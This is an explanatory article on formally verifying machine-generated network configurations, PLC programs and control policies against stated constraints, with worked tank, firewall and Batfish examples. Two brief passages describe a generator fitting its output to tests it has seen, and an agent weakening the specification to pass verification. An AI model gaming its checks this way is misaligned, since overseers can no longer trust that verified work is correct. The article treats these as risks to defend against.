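# Verifying machine-generated configurations and control policies against stated constraints

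## What is checked, and what a check can establish

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to establish whether a system behaves as its owners require. Engineers have long applied it to circuits and programs designed by people, but software now generates a growing share of what needs verifying. Large language models draft router settings and programs for factory equipment. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its behaviour by trial and reward, produces rules for steering and braking. Before anything depends on such output, an engineer has to find out whether it will, for example, keep a tank from overflowing or keep a guest out of a private network.

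The *artefact* is the generated configuration or control policy being checked, and the *generator* is the system that produced it. A *constraint* is a condition that must always hold, as the owners intend it. A *specification* is the same condition in a form that a tool can check, and a *verifier* is a tool that tries to prove or refute that the artefact meets the specification.

### Four kinds of artefact

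A *configuration* is a set of standing instructions for a device, such as the rules in an office router that let visitors on the Wi-Fi reach the internet but not the payroll server. A *controller program* runs in a loop on an industrial computer (a programmable logic controller, or PLC), reading sensors and switching equipment, for example to shut the fill valve when a water tank is nearly full. A *control policy* turns each measurement into an action, often using a neural network, as when a car's automatic emergency brake turns distance and speed into brake pressure. A *single command* is one instruction to one device on one occasion, such as unlocking the front door.

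Language models already write configurations and controller programs. In *The Demo Broke and the Agent Fixed It*, Mattke (2026) describes a live demonstration by Taran Deshpande in which an AI agent designed and launched a small test network, found that no routes had appeared, and debugged its own configuration. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* presents an agent that generates PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors, while engineers review the output. In December 2026, Rockwell Automation and NVIDIA demonstrated an agent that generates PLC code on local hardware. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports that commercial release is expected in early 2027.

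Most learned control policies come from reinforcement learning, though synthesis tools can also derive decision-making components directly from a specification. Single commands increasingly come from agents with access to operational tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys such agents in network and IT operations. It describes a shift from systems that summarised events to ones that plan several steps, call command-line tools and change configurations directly.

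Access rules, PLC programs and individual commands need different checks. A verifier of access rules has to account for every packet that could arrive, and a verifier of a PLC program has to account for every possible sequence of sensor readings. The check on a command depends on the device's state when the command runs, because the same command may be harmless at one time and dangerous at another.

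### The claim behind a verdict

All these checks aim at a claim of the same form. Write C for the artefact, E for a model of its environment, A for the assumptions and φ for the specification. The claim is

C ∥ E ⊨ (A ⇒ φ)

which reads: in every run of C and E together, if the assumptions hold, so does the specification. The environment includes the *plant*, the physical or networked system that the artefact controls. Controller and plant together form a *closed loop*, each acting on the other over time. For a control policy the loop is indispensable, because "apply 30 per cent braking" is neither safe nor unsafe until someone adds a car, a speed and a distance.

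A water tank is 100 cm deep and must never overflow. Its control program reads a level sensor once a second, opening the valve if the reading is below 90 cm and shutting it otherwise. The engineer assumes that the water rises by at most 2 cm a second, that the sensor errs by at most 1 cm, and that the valve takes at most three seconds to shut, during which water may flow at the full rate. If the last reading that kept the valve open was just under 90 cm, the true level was under 91 cm. It can rise 2 cm before the next reading and 6 cm more while the valve shuts, so it stays under 99 cm, and the program meets its specification.

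Every part of that claim can be wrong even when the check's calculations are correct. The program checked may differ from the program that runs, because someone edited it afterwards or because the verifier handles an instruction differently from the PLC. The environment model may leave out a second inlet pipe. The sensor's float may stick at 60 cm, which breaks an assumption, and the program, running as written, will keep filling the tank until it overflows. The specification may omit something the owners care about, such as the tank never running dry.

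Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, explains why a program's correctness never fully guarantees that its owners will be satisfied. A program has access only to what crosses its boundary with the world, here a sensor reading and a valve signal, but the owners care about the water, so meeting their requirements also depends on facts about the world. Easterbrook's example is a building that only authorised people may enter. The specification has the door unlock for a valid password, and the designers assume that people keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the software meets its specification, but unauthorised people can still enter.

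The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, drawing on the requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, describes the same distinction in terms of grammar. Requirements and specifications are in the optative mood, stating how things should be because of the machine, while assumptions are in the indicative, stating how things are regardless of it. A verifier can work out what follows from an assumption, but someone has to inspect the tank to find out whether the assumption is true. Easterbrook treats whether a program satisfies a precise specification as an objective question that can be checked automatically, and separates it from whether anyone found all the relevant requirements and facts.

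### Verdicts and sound verifiers

A verifier can return three verdicts. The first, *proved*, means that the claim holds for every run of the model. The second, *refuted*, comes with a *counterexample*, a concrete packet, input sequence or starting state for which the specification fails. If the generator had set the tank's threshold at 96 cm instead of 90, the counterexample would be a reading of 95.9 cm from a sensor that reads 1 cm low, followed by full inflow. The water would reach 98.9 cm before the next reading and overflow while the valve was shutting. An engineer can replay that sequence to see the fault.

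The remaining verdict is *unknown*. Sometimes the tool has run out of time or memory, but there is also a theoretical limit. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that no program can answer every non-trivial question about all possible runs of any program, so any automatic tool will leave some questions unanswered. An unknown verdict is not grounds for release, and the engineer needs to simplify the artefact, refine the model or look for other evidence.

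A verifier is *sound* if it never reports "safe" for an artefact that is unsafe in its model. Most sound verifiers use *over-approximation*. They compute a larger, simpler set of states that is certain to contain every state the system can reach, since computing the reachable states exactly may be impossible. Cousot pictures the system's runs as curves and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. If the larger set does not overlap the zone, no run can enter it.

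The drawback is false alarms. If the tank's valve takes four seconds to shut, the calculation above gives a bound of 101 cm, so the proof fails. But a real valve may reduce the flow evenly as it closes. Only about half as much water then enters during those four seconds, the level stays under 97 cm, and the overflow exists only in the crude model. A finer model removes this alarm but takes more computation, and Cousot shows that no refinement eliminates false alarms for every program. An engineer therefore needs to replay a reported violation on a more exact model before rewriting the program.

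Proofs about systems that run indefinitely usually rest on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Finding one takes some care. "The water is below 100 cm" is true of the original tank, but it does not preserve itself: a level of 99.5 cm with the valve open satisfies it, and half a second later the tank overflows. A more detailed property does the job:

- while the valve is open, the level is below 91 cm plus 2 cm for each second since the last reading;
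- while it is shutting, the level is below 93 cm plus 2 cm for each second since the signal to shut;
- once it is shut, the level is below 99 cm.

An empty tank with a closed valve satisfies this condition, and no step of the program or plant breaks it. Checking the initial state and one arbitrary step therefore covers runs of any length.

### From testing to proof

Testing runs the artefact on chosen inputs, and simulation does the same with a model in place of the plant. Both cover only a finite number of runs. Suppose an engineer simulates the tank with a valve that snaps shut after six seconds, an accurate sensor and an inflow of 1 cm a second. The water peaks below 97 cm every time the engineer runs the simulation. With a sensor that reads low and an inflow of 2 cm a second, the same tank would need walls 105 cm high.

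A bounded check covers all inputs, but only for runs up to a fixed length, so it misses errors that occur later. A bounded check of the tank's first 30 seconds, starting from empty, would consider every permitted inflow and every sensor error. It would also pass a program that never shuts the valve, because the water cannot rise above 60 cm in that time. Cousot therefore does not count such a check as a proof unless a further argument shows that nothing new can happen after the bound.

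A full proof covers every run of the model, however long, so it is the strongest of these methods against rare combinations of events. However, it cannot detect errors in the model itself. A test on the physical tank tries very few cases, but it uses the real sensor and might catch a sticking float, which the proof assumed would not occur. Engineers with the resources to do so have good reason to use both methods.

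### "Never" and "eventually"

The tank's constraint is that something must never happen. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) called such conditions *safety* properties and distinguished them from *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually happens. For a router, never passing guest traffic to the payroll server is a safety property, and eventually delivering every permitted packet is a liveness property.

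*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines the difference precisely. A run satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite opening stretch of it does, where a finite stretch is treated as a run that then stays in its last state forever. A violation can therefore be traced to a particular step, such as the one at which the water went over the rim. Any finite stretch can be continued into a run that satisfies a given liveness property, so watching a run for a finite time cannot prove a violation. A packet that has not arrived, for example, might still arrive later. Every property combines a safety part and a liveness part, a result Lamport credits to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. Temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" and "eventually", can express both kinds of property.

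A system can satisfy safety properties, which state what must never happen, without doing anything useful. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, points out that a rule against two processes using a shared resource at once is trivially satisfied if neither ever uses it. Similarly, a tank whose inlet valve never opens will not overflow, and a router that drops every packet satisfies a rule that guests must not reach the payroll system. A verifier that checks only safety properties will accept both, so a generator can pass the check without producing anything better.

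Inaction is not always safe either. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish passive safety, where a system stays safe if it performs no actions, from active safety, which concerns the actions it does perform. The tank with its valve shut is passively safe, but a car closing on a stopped lorry is not, because its emergency brake must act to prevent a collision.

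In practice, engineers often replace "eventually" with a deadline. This turns a liveness property, such as "the tank refills eventually", into a safety property, such as "the tank refills within ten minutes", because a failure can be detected once the ten minutes have passed. Lamport still defends the version without a deadline as a useful compromise, since exact timing is laborious to model and a program that never finishes also misses any deadline. Both versions need assumptions, such as that the water main is on, because no controller can refill the tank otherwise.

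### Checking without trusting the generator

The claim C ∥ E ⊨ (A ⇒ φ) does not depend on where C came from. A sound verifier treats a program the same way whether an engineer or a language model wrote it, just as anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing who found the factors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point by treating generated artefacts as proposals whose correctness must rest on evidence that others can check independently. A generator's error rate affects how much repair work follows, but not what a proof means.

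Checking shifts trust from the generator to the verifier, the environment model, the assumptions and the specification. If one language model writes both the program and the specification, the same misreading of the owners' wishes can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. Zheng and colleagues therefore want generated specifications checked as well, for consistency and for a traceable link to the system's requirements. Tests are also less independent of the generator than proofs are, because a generator that has seen the tests can fit its output to them.

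Siemens describes its agent as validating what it writes through multi-step reasoning and self-correction. This self-review may well remove errors, but it supplies no independent evidence that the result is correct. In the demonstration that Mattke describes, the agent did have outside evidence of a fault, because router output showed no routes. Missing routes are easy to notice, but an extra route from the guest network to payroll would have left every service working and given the agent nothing to debug. Finding such a route requires a specification that forbids it and a check that the agent cannot skip. Bilal and colleagues therefore include non-bypassable gates in their definition of each level of autonomy.

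### The order of work

Engineers first turn the owners' constraints into specifications and recorded assumptions. The generator then produces an artefact, and the verifier checks it. After a refutation or an unknown verdict, engineers repair the artefact or request a new one (*regeneration*), then check every specification again, since a repair can break one that held before (a *regression*). Someone then judges whether the evidence justifies release and confirms that the approval still fits the current state of the system. In operation, a *monitor* checks specifications against live events, and a *safety filter* corrects unsafe commands or blocks them, with a trusted *fallback* action as a replacement. The artefact needs *revalidation* when the plant, the network or the constraints change. Farrell and colleagues warn that operation outside the known assumptions can invalidate earlier results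 even if the artefact has not changed.

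## Stating the constraints and testing that they mean what was intended

### From a sentence to a specification

The safety document for a hot-water vessel might contain two rules: the water must not get too hot, and the controller must react to an over-temperature alarm in good time. No verifier can check either rule as written. An engineer first names the signals, using T for the reading from the sensor at the top of the vessel and *alarm* for the state of the alarm relay. Next, the owner decides that "too hot" means above 80 °C, that "in good time" means the heater switches off within ten seconds, and that one reading a second is enough. The engineer then picks a logic that can express both rules, writes the formulas and asks the owner to confirm them.

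Much of this work consists of making decisions that the original document left open, and any later proof depends on them. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct formal ones, because different hazards sometimes led to the same rule. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, whose laboratory experience supplied the missing numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

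### Three notations

Network operators can state constraints as predicates over routers and address ranges. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Config2Spec*, define these among others:

- reachability(r, p): traffic from router r can reach the addresses p, as when guests can reach the internet;
- isolation(r, p): traffic from r cannot reach p, as when guests cannot reach the payroll server;
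- waypoint(r, w, p): traffic from r to p passes through w, as when everything bound for payroll crosses a firewall.

Such a predicate also needs a *failure model*, which fixes how many links may be down at once. In a five-router example from Birkner and colleagues, a filter on one link blocks traffic from router 5 to a network called p1, so isolation(5, p1) holds when every link is working. If either of two particular links fails, the routers find another path that avoids the filter, and the traffic gets through. The configuration therefore meets the constraint only if the owner did not want isolation to survive such a failure.

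Engineers often use *linear temporal logic* (LTL) to state constraints on behaviour over time. Its formulas describe sequences of states. G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". The formula G(alarm → F heater_off) requires that whenever the alarm is on, the heater is off then or at some later point. It sets no deadline, so a heater that runs for another hour before switching off still satisfies it.

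*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds time limits and real-valued signals. Each basic condition requires a function to be at or above zero, as in *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control* (2025). "Never above 80" becomes G(80 − T ≥ 0), and the alarm rule becomes G(alarm → F[0,10] heater_off), with time in seconds.

An STL formula also has a *robustness* value, which measures how far a run is from breaking the formula, or how badly it breaks it. For "always", robustness is the smallest margin at any point in the run. Readings of 72, 76 and 79 give

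ρ = min(80 − 72, 80 − 76, 80 − 79) = min(8, 4, 1) = 1.

A fourth reading of 83 would lower the robustness to −3, a violation by three degrees. For "eventually", robustness is the largest margin, because one reading within the limit is enough to satisfy the constraint. Suppose the water must fall to 70 or below within a minute of an alarm, and the readings in that minute are 78, 74 and 69. The margins are −8, −4 and 1, so the robustness is again 1.

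A robustness of 1 means that the verdict would stay the same if every reading were off by less than one degree. If the thermometer is accurate only to two degrees, the water may have exceeded 80. The readings would also miss a spike that occurred between them. Engineers also need to scale their signals before combining them in one formula, since a margin of one degree and a margin of one bar are not comparable. Monitors built from these formulas can compute robustness while the system runs.

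### Translating requirements into logic

One way to get from English to logic is to restrict the English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which Chakraborty and colleagues used, has a structured language with fields for the operating mode, the triggering condition, the component, the probability, the timing and the response. Fixed rules then turn each sentence into a formula. For the robot, one sentence was "Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied". With p for the condition and q for the response, FRET generates

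G((¬p ∧ X p) → X F[0,30] q) ∧ (p → F[0,30] q).

The first half of the formula covers each moment at which p turns from false to true, and the second covers a run in which p is true from the start. An owner reading the sentence could easily miss that the robot has no duty to try again if the first correction fails and p stays true, because "upon" refers only to the moment of change. The owner could also miss that 30 counts steps of the model, so it means 30 seconds only if each step lasts one second. When the writer leaves the timing field blank, FRET reads it as "eventually". Four of the 117 requirements had a blank timing field, so no finite run can violate them.

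Engineers can reuse the same requirement across different tools. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) covers four case studies in which engineers used FRET requirements for model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification. For controller programs, a few patterns may be enough. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes five templates (mutual exclusion, invariant, absence, response and reachability) that engineers can fill in without knowing temporal logic.

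Language models can translate unrestricted English, and according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) they are now the most common approach. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six general-purpose models, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, though someone still had to recognise the correct one. The sample is small, and newer models may well do better.

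Some of the errors are hard to spot. One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini produced G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), which means that if automatic mode is selected and neither condition holds, override is permitted at the next step. When e or h holds, the left side is false and the implication is true whatever the system does, so a system that permits override in the forbidden situations passes. The formula needs a second clause, such as G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Similar mistakes recurred across the models, and only 17 per cent of all attempts at this requirement succeeded.

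Combining the two approaches seems to help. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that in one project, translating ambiguous requirements into FRET's language first gave much more accurate results than translating them directly into logic. It also cites earlier work in which a structured intermediate step raised correctness by 18 to 43 per cent. The intermediate sentence is also easier for an engineer to read than the logic.

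### Asking the owner to confirm it

Only the owner knows what was intended, so the owner has to confirm the constraints, but people are not very good at this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of signal temporal logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game. They were right 45 per cent of the time. MIT News reports that accuracy was about the same whether people saw the raw formula, a version closer to English or a decision tree. Participants with training in formal methods did only slightly better than novices but were much more confident, and participants generally tended to trust the specifications they were shown.

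Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, had some participants construct example runs before answering, to try to improve their accuracy. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, where guessing would have given 50, and constructing examples made no significant difference. The formulas had 43 to 97 symbols, and the participants were not judging machinery they knew well, so an owner checking "never above 80" would probably do better. Even so, an owner's approval of a page of formulas is weak evidence that the formulas are right.

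Another option is to state the constraints in language much closer to ordinary English. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a verifier called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. The owner confirms a query such as "install numpy in virtual environment at /user/home/venv", which looks like English but has a precise meaning.

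A *knowledge base* fills in technical details that the owner may not know. On Debian Linux, for example, the package for "numpy" is called python3-numpy. Experts have to enter such facts by hand, which keeps a language model's guesses about package names out of the specification.

Astrogator then translates the query and the generated program into the same simple language, which describes changes to a computer's state. A *symbolic interpreter* runs each of them from an unknown starting state. If the program checks whether a file exists, the interpreter follows both possibilities and records the starting conditions and changes for each. Finally, for every case in the query, Astrogator looks for a case in the program that has compatible starting conditions and makes all the required changes. Because Astrogator compares changes rather than final states, a program fails if it relies on a file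 already existing when it was supposed to create that file.

Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs that six language models had written for 21 tasks, using tests on virtual machines to decide which programs were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 wrong ones. It rejected most of the remaining correct programs because its knowledge base held only one answer when several were valid, such as one of two addresses for the same code repository.

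The wrong programs that passed are more worrying, and 49 of the 70 came from a single task. The instruction was to copy a file from one path to another, and Councilman and colleagues meant both paths to be on the remote machine. All six models copied the file from the controlling computer. Astrogator accepted these programs because the required file did appear, and its contents would be right if the controlling computer held an identical file. Astrogator listed that assumption in its output, where a user could have caught the error, but the evaluation counted programs as accepted without anyone reviewing the list. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, so the results do not show how well owners would write or confirm them.

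### Mining a specification from a working network

Many networks have no written specification. Engineers have added to the configuration over the years, and some of them have since left. *Specification mining* extracts the properties that an existing network has.

Config2Spec, a system built by Birkner and colleagues, derives a specification from a configuration and a failure model. It starts with a large set of candidate predicates and an empty set of confirmed ones. In some rounds it picks a combination of failed links, works out where traffic would go, and deletes every candidate that does not hold. In others it uses a verifier to check whether a group of candidates holds under all the permitted failures, and adds them to the confirmed set if so. The specification is complete when the two sets are equal. For a topology of 158 routers, this took up to 2.7 hours with one routing protocol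 and 13.7 hours with another.

Birkner and colleagues call Config2Spec's output precise because it contains every property of the supported kinds that holds under the given configuration, and no others. But the configuration itself may be wrong. If someone forgot the rule that separates guests from payroll, Config2Spec will list reachability(guest, payroll) as a property of the network. If an engineer then adopts the list as a specification, this security hole becomes a requirement, and the verifier will report a regression when a later configuration closes it.

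Mined properties are therefore best treated as questions for the network's owners. A missing property can be as informative as a listed one. In the five-router example, isolation(5, p1) does not appear when one link may fail, which would alert an operator who had relied on the filter. But the full list can be hard to review. For Internet2, a real network with only ten routers, Config2Spec found 3,962 properties that survive any single link failure. In *Config2Spec*, Birkner (2021) suggests mining the network before and after a proposed change and comparing the two lists, so that an engineer has to explain only the differences. The comparison covers only forwarding, so it would miss, for example, a change in the size of the routing tables.

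### Testing the specification

Before using a specification to judge an artefact, engineers can test it on artefacts whose correct verdicts they already know. Suppose a language model has translated "the water never goes above 80" as G(T ≥ 80 → F[0,5] heater_off), which means that whenever the reading reaches 80, the heater is off within five seconds. Testing this plausible translation on three simple controllers shows what is wrong with it.

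| Controller | Highest temperature | Correct verdict | Formula's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the heater off at 75 | 77 | accept | accept, but the trigger never occurs |
| Turns the heater off four seconds after reaching 80 | 84 | reject | accept |
| Holds the water at 80 with the heater on low | 80 | accept | reject |

The first controller passes *vacuously*. In *LASA* (2025), a system satisfies a formula vacuously when some part of the formula does not affect the result. To check for this, the engineer replaces heater_off with "false" and runs the verifier again. If the formula still passes, T never reaches 80 in the model. This is harmless here because the controller keeps the water cool. But the formula would also pass if someone had connected T to a signal that runs from 0 to 1, and the proof would then be worthless. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic detection of vacuous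 passes to work in 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now include it as a standard step.

Learned policies need the same check. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) points out that a run can satisfy a temporal formula for reasons unrelated to the formula's purpose. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its dock satisfies every rule about how to behave at crossings. The paper proposes measuring vacuity for a whole policy.

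The second controller is a deliberately broken artefact, or *mutant*. A specification that accepts it is too weak. Tools can generate mutants in bulk by making small changes to working programs. *MutDafny* (2025) describes 118,458 mutants of 794 programs written in Dafny, a language with built-in specifications. On average, the specifications rejected 82 per cent of each program's mutants. Some changes leave a program's behaviour as it was, so not every accepted mutant reveals a weakness in the specification, and a person has to inspect them. Inspection of 24 files revealed five weaknesses.

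The third controller is a valid alternative, and a specification that rejects it is too strict. This often happens when the writer describes one way of meeting the constraint instead of the constraint itself. The formula G(80 − T ≥ 0) classifies all three controllers correctly because it constrains only the water.

A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification for it that covered only lowercase input, did not determine the exact result, and excluded valid inputs such as "+". The program verified without errors against this specification, and also against an empty one, which is true of every program.

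In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test to score language models. A generated specification had to accept known correct results for a programming problem and reject results from mutants. The best model succeeded on 28 per cent of 164 problems and the worst on about 1 per cent. These figures probably understate how good the specifications were, because acceptance required a formal proof for every correct case. Even when experts wrote the specifications, the model that was best at proving could prove every correct case for only 50 of the 164 problems.

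Constraints that are each sensible can also conflict. The dressing robot had to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk, but other rules required it to use more than one means of communication, such as speech and a screen, before confirming. FRET found the conflict with a *realisability* check, which tests whether any controller could meet all the requirements whatever the environment does. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a rewording but did not report whether it removed every conflict. The checks also timed out on some groups of requirements and ignored any probabilities the requirements contained.

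A *satisfiability* check is weaker, testing only whether some run meets every requirement. "Open the valve whenever the operator presses fill" and "never overflow" pass this check because the operator might never press the button, but no controller can guarantee both if the operator keeps pressing it. Satisfiability is still worth checking first. *STLSat* (2026) explains that automated tools can settle it for STL requirements in seconds and can identify the subset that conflicts.

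Assumptions need the same treatment, and mistakes in them are more dangerous. If the assumptions conflict, A can never hold, so the claim from the previous section, C ∥ E ⊨ (A ⇒ φ), is automatically true and every artefact passes. Someone will notice conflicting constraints, because they make every artefact fail.

### Keeping the specification separate from the generator

If the controller and the specification share a misreading of the requirements, a proof will not reveal it. This has already happened with generated controller code and generated properties. An agent that can edit the specification while trying to pass the check might also weaken the formula, since that may be easier than fixing the program. The owner should therefore approve the specification before generation starts, and the generator should not have permission to change it.

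The benefit of having a separate author write the specification depends on whether that author and the generator make different mistakes. Suppose each misreads one requirement in ten. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same requirement about one time in a hundred, and even then they may misread it differently, so the check fails and exposes the problem. If ambiguous wording in the requirements causes both to err, they may misread the same requirement nearly one time in ten.

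Using a different language model may not provide much independence. The six models in the Astrogator experiment came from different developers, and all of them misread the instruction to copy a file. The models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested also shared the mistake about manual override. A second model will catch slips specific to the first, but it may well misread English in the same ways. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that nobody should accept generated properties at face value. Zheng and colleagues also want engineers to compare generated specifications with the system's observed behaviour.

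A human author who works from different material offers more. An engineer who derives constraints from the hazard analysis, without seeing the generated program or its prompt, has a fair chance of noticing that "copy the file" could mean two things. But working independently doesn't help when nobody thinks of a constraint. If neither the safety document nor the hazard analysis mentions that the vessel's pipes can freeze, two authors working separately will probably both omit it. Records of past incidents, or a conversation with the people who maintain the vessel in winter, would be more likely to reveal the risk.

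## Checking network configurations and access rules before rollout

### From a rule list to a formula

A firewall goes down an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches the packet. Suppose a company gives its guests addresses in 10.2.0.0/16, which means every address beginning with 10.2, while its staff have other addresses beginning with 10. Guests must never reach the management hosts, which engineers use to control the network and which have addresses in 10.9.0.0/24 (every address beginning with 10.9.0). A language model generates this list:

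1. permit traffic from 10.0.0.0/8 to 10.9.0.0/24 on port 22, the port for remote login;
2. deny all traffic from 10.2.0.0/16 to 10.9.0.0/24;
3. permit all traffic from 10.0.0.0/8.

Rule 2 repeats the constraint almost word for word, so a reviewer in a hurry might approve the list. To check it, a verifier turns each rule's condition into a formula about the packet's header, here m₁, m₂ and m₃. For example, m₂ is true when the source address begins with 10.2 and the destination begins with 10.9.0. A packet gets through if it matches a permit rule and none of the rules above it, and the firewall drops any packet that matches no rule:

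permit = m₁ ∨ (m₃ ∧ ¬m₁ ∧ ¬m₂)

The forbidden packets are those from a guest to a management host, the same condition as m₂. The verifier therefore gives permit ∧ m₂ to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The part in brackets requires m₂ to be false, so it cannot supply a solution. But m₁ and m₂ can both be true, because guest addresses also begin with 10. The solver returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.2.0.7 to 10.9.0.5 on port 22.

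Putting rule 2 first fixes the list and still lets staff log in. The formula becomes (m₁ ∧ ¬m₂) ∨ (m₃ ∧ ¬m₁ ∧ ¬m₂), and both parts now require m₂ to be false. The solver finds no packet that satisfies permit ∧ m₂, which proves that the constraint holds for every possible packet.

Testing could not give the same assurance, because the addresses, ports and protocol number in a header take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. A verifier instead handles whole sets of packets at once. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how Batfish, a widely used network verifier, stores these sets as *binary decision diagrams*. A diagram branches on one header bit at a time, merges identical branches and leaves out bits that make no difference. The set of packets whose source address begins with 10.2 takes 16 branching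 points, because the other 88 bits are left out. For a fixed order of bits, each set has exactly one diagram, so the verifier can tell immediately whether a set is empty.

### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Owners who have never written down all the traffic they want to forbid may still trust the policy they have. In that case an engineer can check that a new policy permits nothing the old one forbade, by asking the solver for a packet that satisfies

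permit_new ∧ ¬permit_old

If the corrected list is in force and the generator proposes the original order, the solver returns the guest's login packet again. A list that denies everything would pass this test, so engineers should also run the reverse check, permit_old ∧ ¬permit_new, to find traffic that would lose access.

Some changes are meant to grant access. If a supplier at 192.0.2.10 needs to reach the company's web server on port 443, the engineer can require that the new policy differ from the old one only by allowing that traffic. None of these comparisons will reveal unintended access that the old policy already allowed.

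The same test works for cloud permissions, where a policy governs requests (who wants to do what to which file or service) instead of packets. Amazon's Zelkova translates the access policies of its cloud services into formulas and compares them with a solver. Amazon also designed Cedar, an open-source language for writing an application's permissions, so that tools could analyse policies in this way. In both cases a matching "deny" overrides every "allow", wherever it stands in the policy:

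allowed = (a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(d₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ …)

The ordering mistake in the firewall example therefore cannot happen, but a generator can still write an "allow" rule that is too broad. Suppose it replaces "the payroll team may read the salary files" with "employees may read files in the finance folder". If the salary files are in that folder, the solver can return a request from somebody in marketing to read one of them.

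When a firewall has to respond to an attack within seconds, a person may not have time to review the new rule. Samdaliri and Yao propose an automatic check in *PACE*. They had ChatGPT-5 generate 1,000 rules, such as one that drops traffic to a suspicious address on port 22. A Python program compared each rule with lists of essential services and protected addresses, and looked for conflicts between rules. It also limited the length of chains of dependent rules and confirmed that an earlier verified policy was available as a fallback.

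Of the 1,000 rules, 963 passed at the first attempt. Samdaliri and Yao attribute most of the rejections to chains that were too long, but by their own figures 23 of the 37 rejected rules failed the comparison with the lists, and the other 14 failed because of their chains. The pass rate does not show how useful the rules were, since a rule that blocks an address nobody uses would pass. Samdaliri and Yao have not yet built the part of the system that would enforce the rules.

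Some researchers argue that verified policies can be combined without rechecking the whole set, provided that conflicts between rules are transitive (if A conflicts with B and B with C, then A conflicts with C). Ordinary firewall rules do not meet this condition. "Drop web traffic from host X" conflicts with "permit everything from X", which conflicts with "drop logins from X", but the two "drop" rules are compatible. Checking the combined list is therefore safer, especially since the order of the rules can matter as much as their contents.

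### From configuration files to forwarding behaviour

A correct rule list protects only the traffic that passes through it, and a guest's packet might take a path that avoids the firewall. A device on the way might also replace the guest's address with one that the "deny" rule does not match. Both possibilities depend on the rest of the network. Routers work out their routes while running, using their own configuration and information from neighbouring routers. Engineers call this process the *control plane* and the resulting forwarding tables the *data plane*.

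Batfish computes the data plane from the configuration files before anyone installs them. Fogel, Fung and colleagues introduced it in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* with an example based on a real university network. Router n2 connects to a private network, 10.0.0.0/24, which a customer should be able to reach but an outside provider should not. The provider's traffic enters through router n3, so the operators configured n3 to discard anything addressed to the private network. A third router, n1, connects the customer to both n2 and n3.

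Each manufacturer has its own configuration language, so Batfish first parses all the files into a common form. One entry might record that n1 has a link to n2 with a cost of 1.

The engineer supplies an *environment*, which lists the working links and the routes that neighbouring networks announce. Batfish then computes the routes by simulating the routers exchanging them until no router changes its choice. In the example, n2 announces a route to the private network. n3 also announces its discard rule as though it were a route, because of another line in its configuration. The two routes have the same cost, so n1 divides its traffic between them.

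Batfish builds a forwarding graph with a node for each forwarding table and each access list, and labels every connection between them with the set of packets that can cross it. For example, the connections from n1 to n2 and from n1 to n3 both carry packets for 10.0.0.0/24.

Batfish starts with a set of packets at one node and passes it along each connection, keeping only the packets that the connection's label allows. It combines the sets that arrive at each node and stops when no set grows any further. To check that guests are isolated from payroll, it starts with all guest packets and tests whether the set at the payroll server is empty. To check that payroll traffic crosses a firewall, it adds one bit to every packet to record whether the packet has crossed one.

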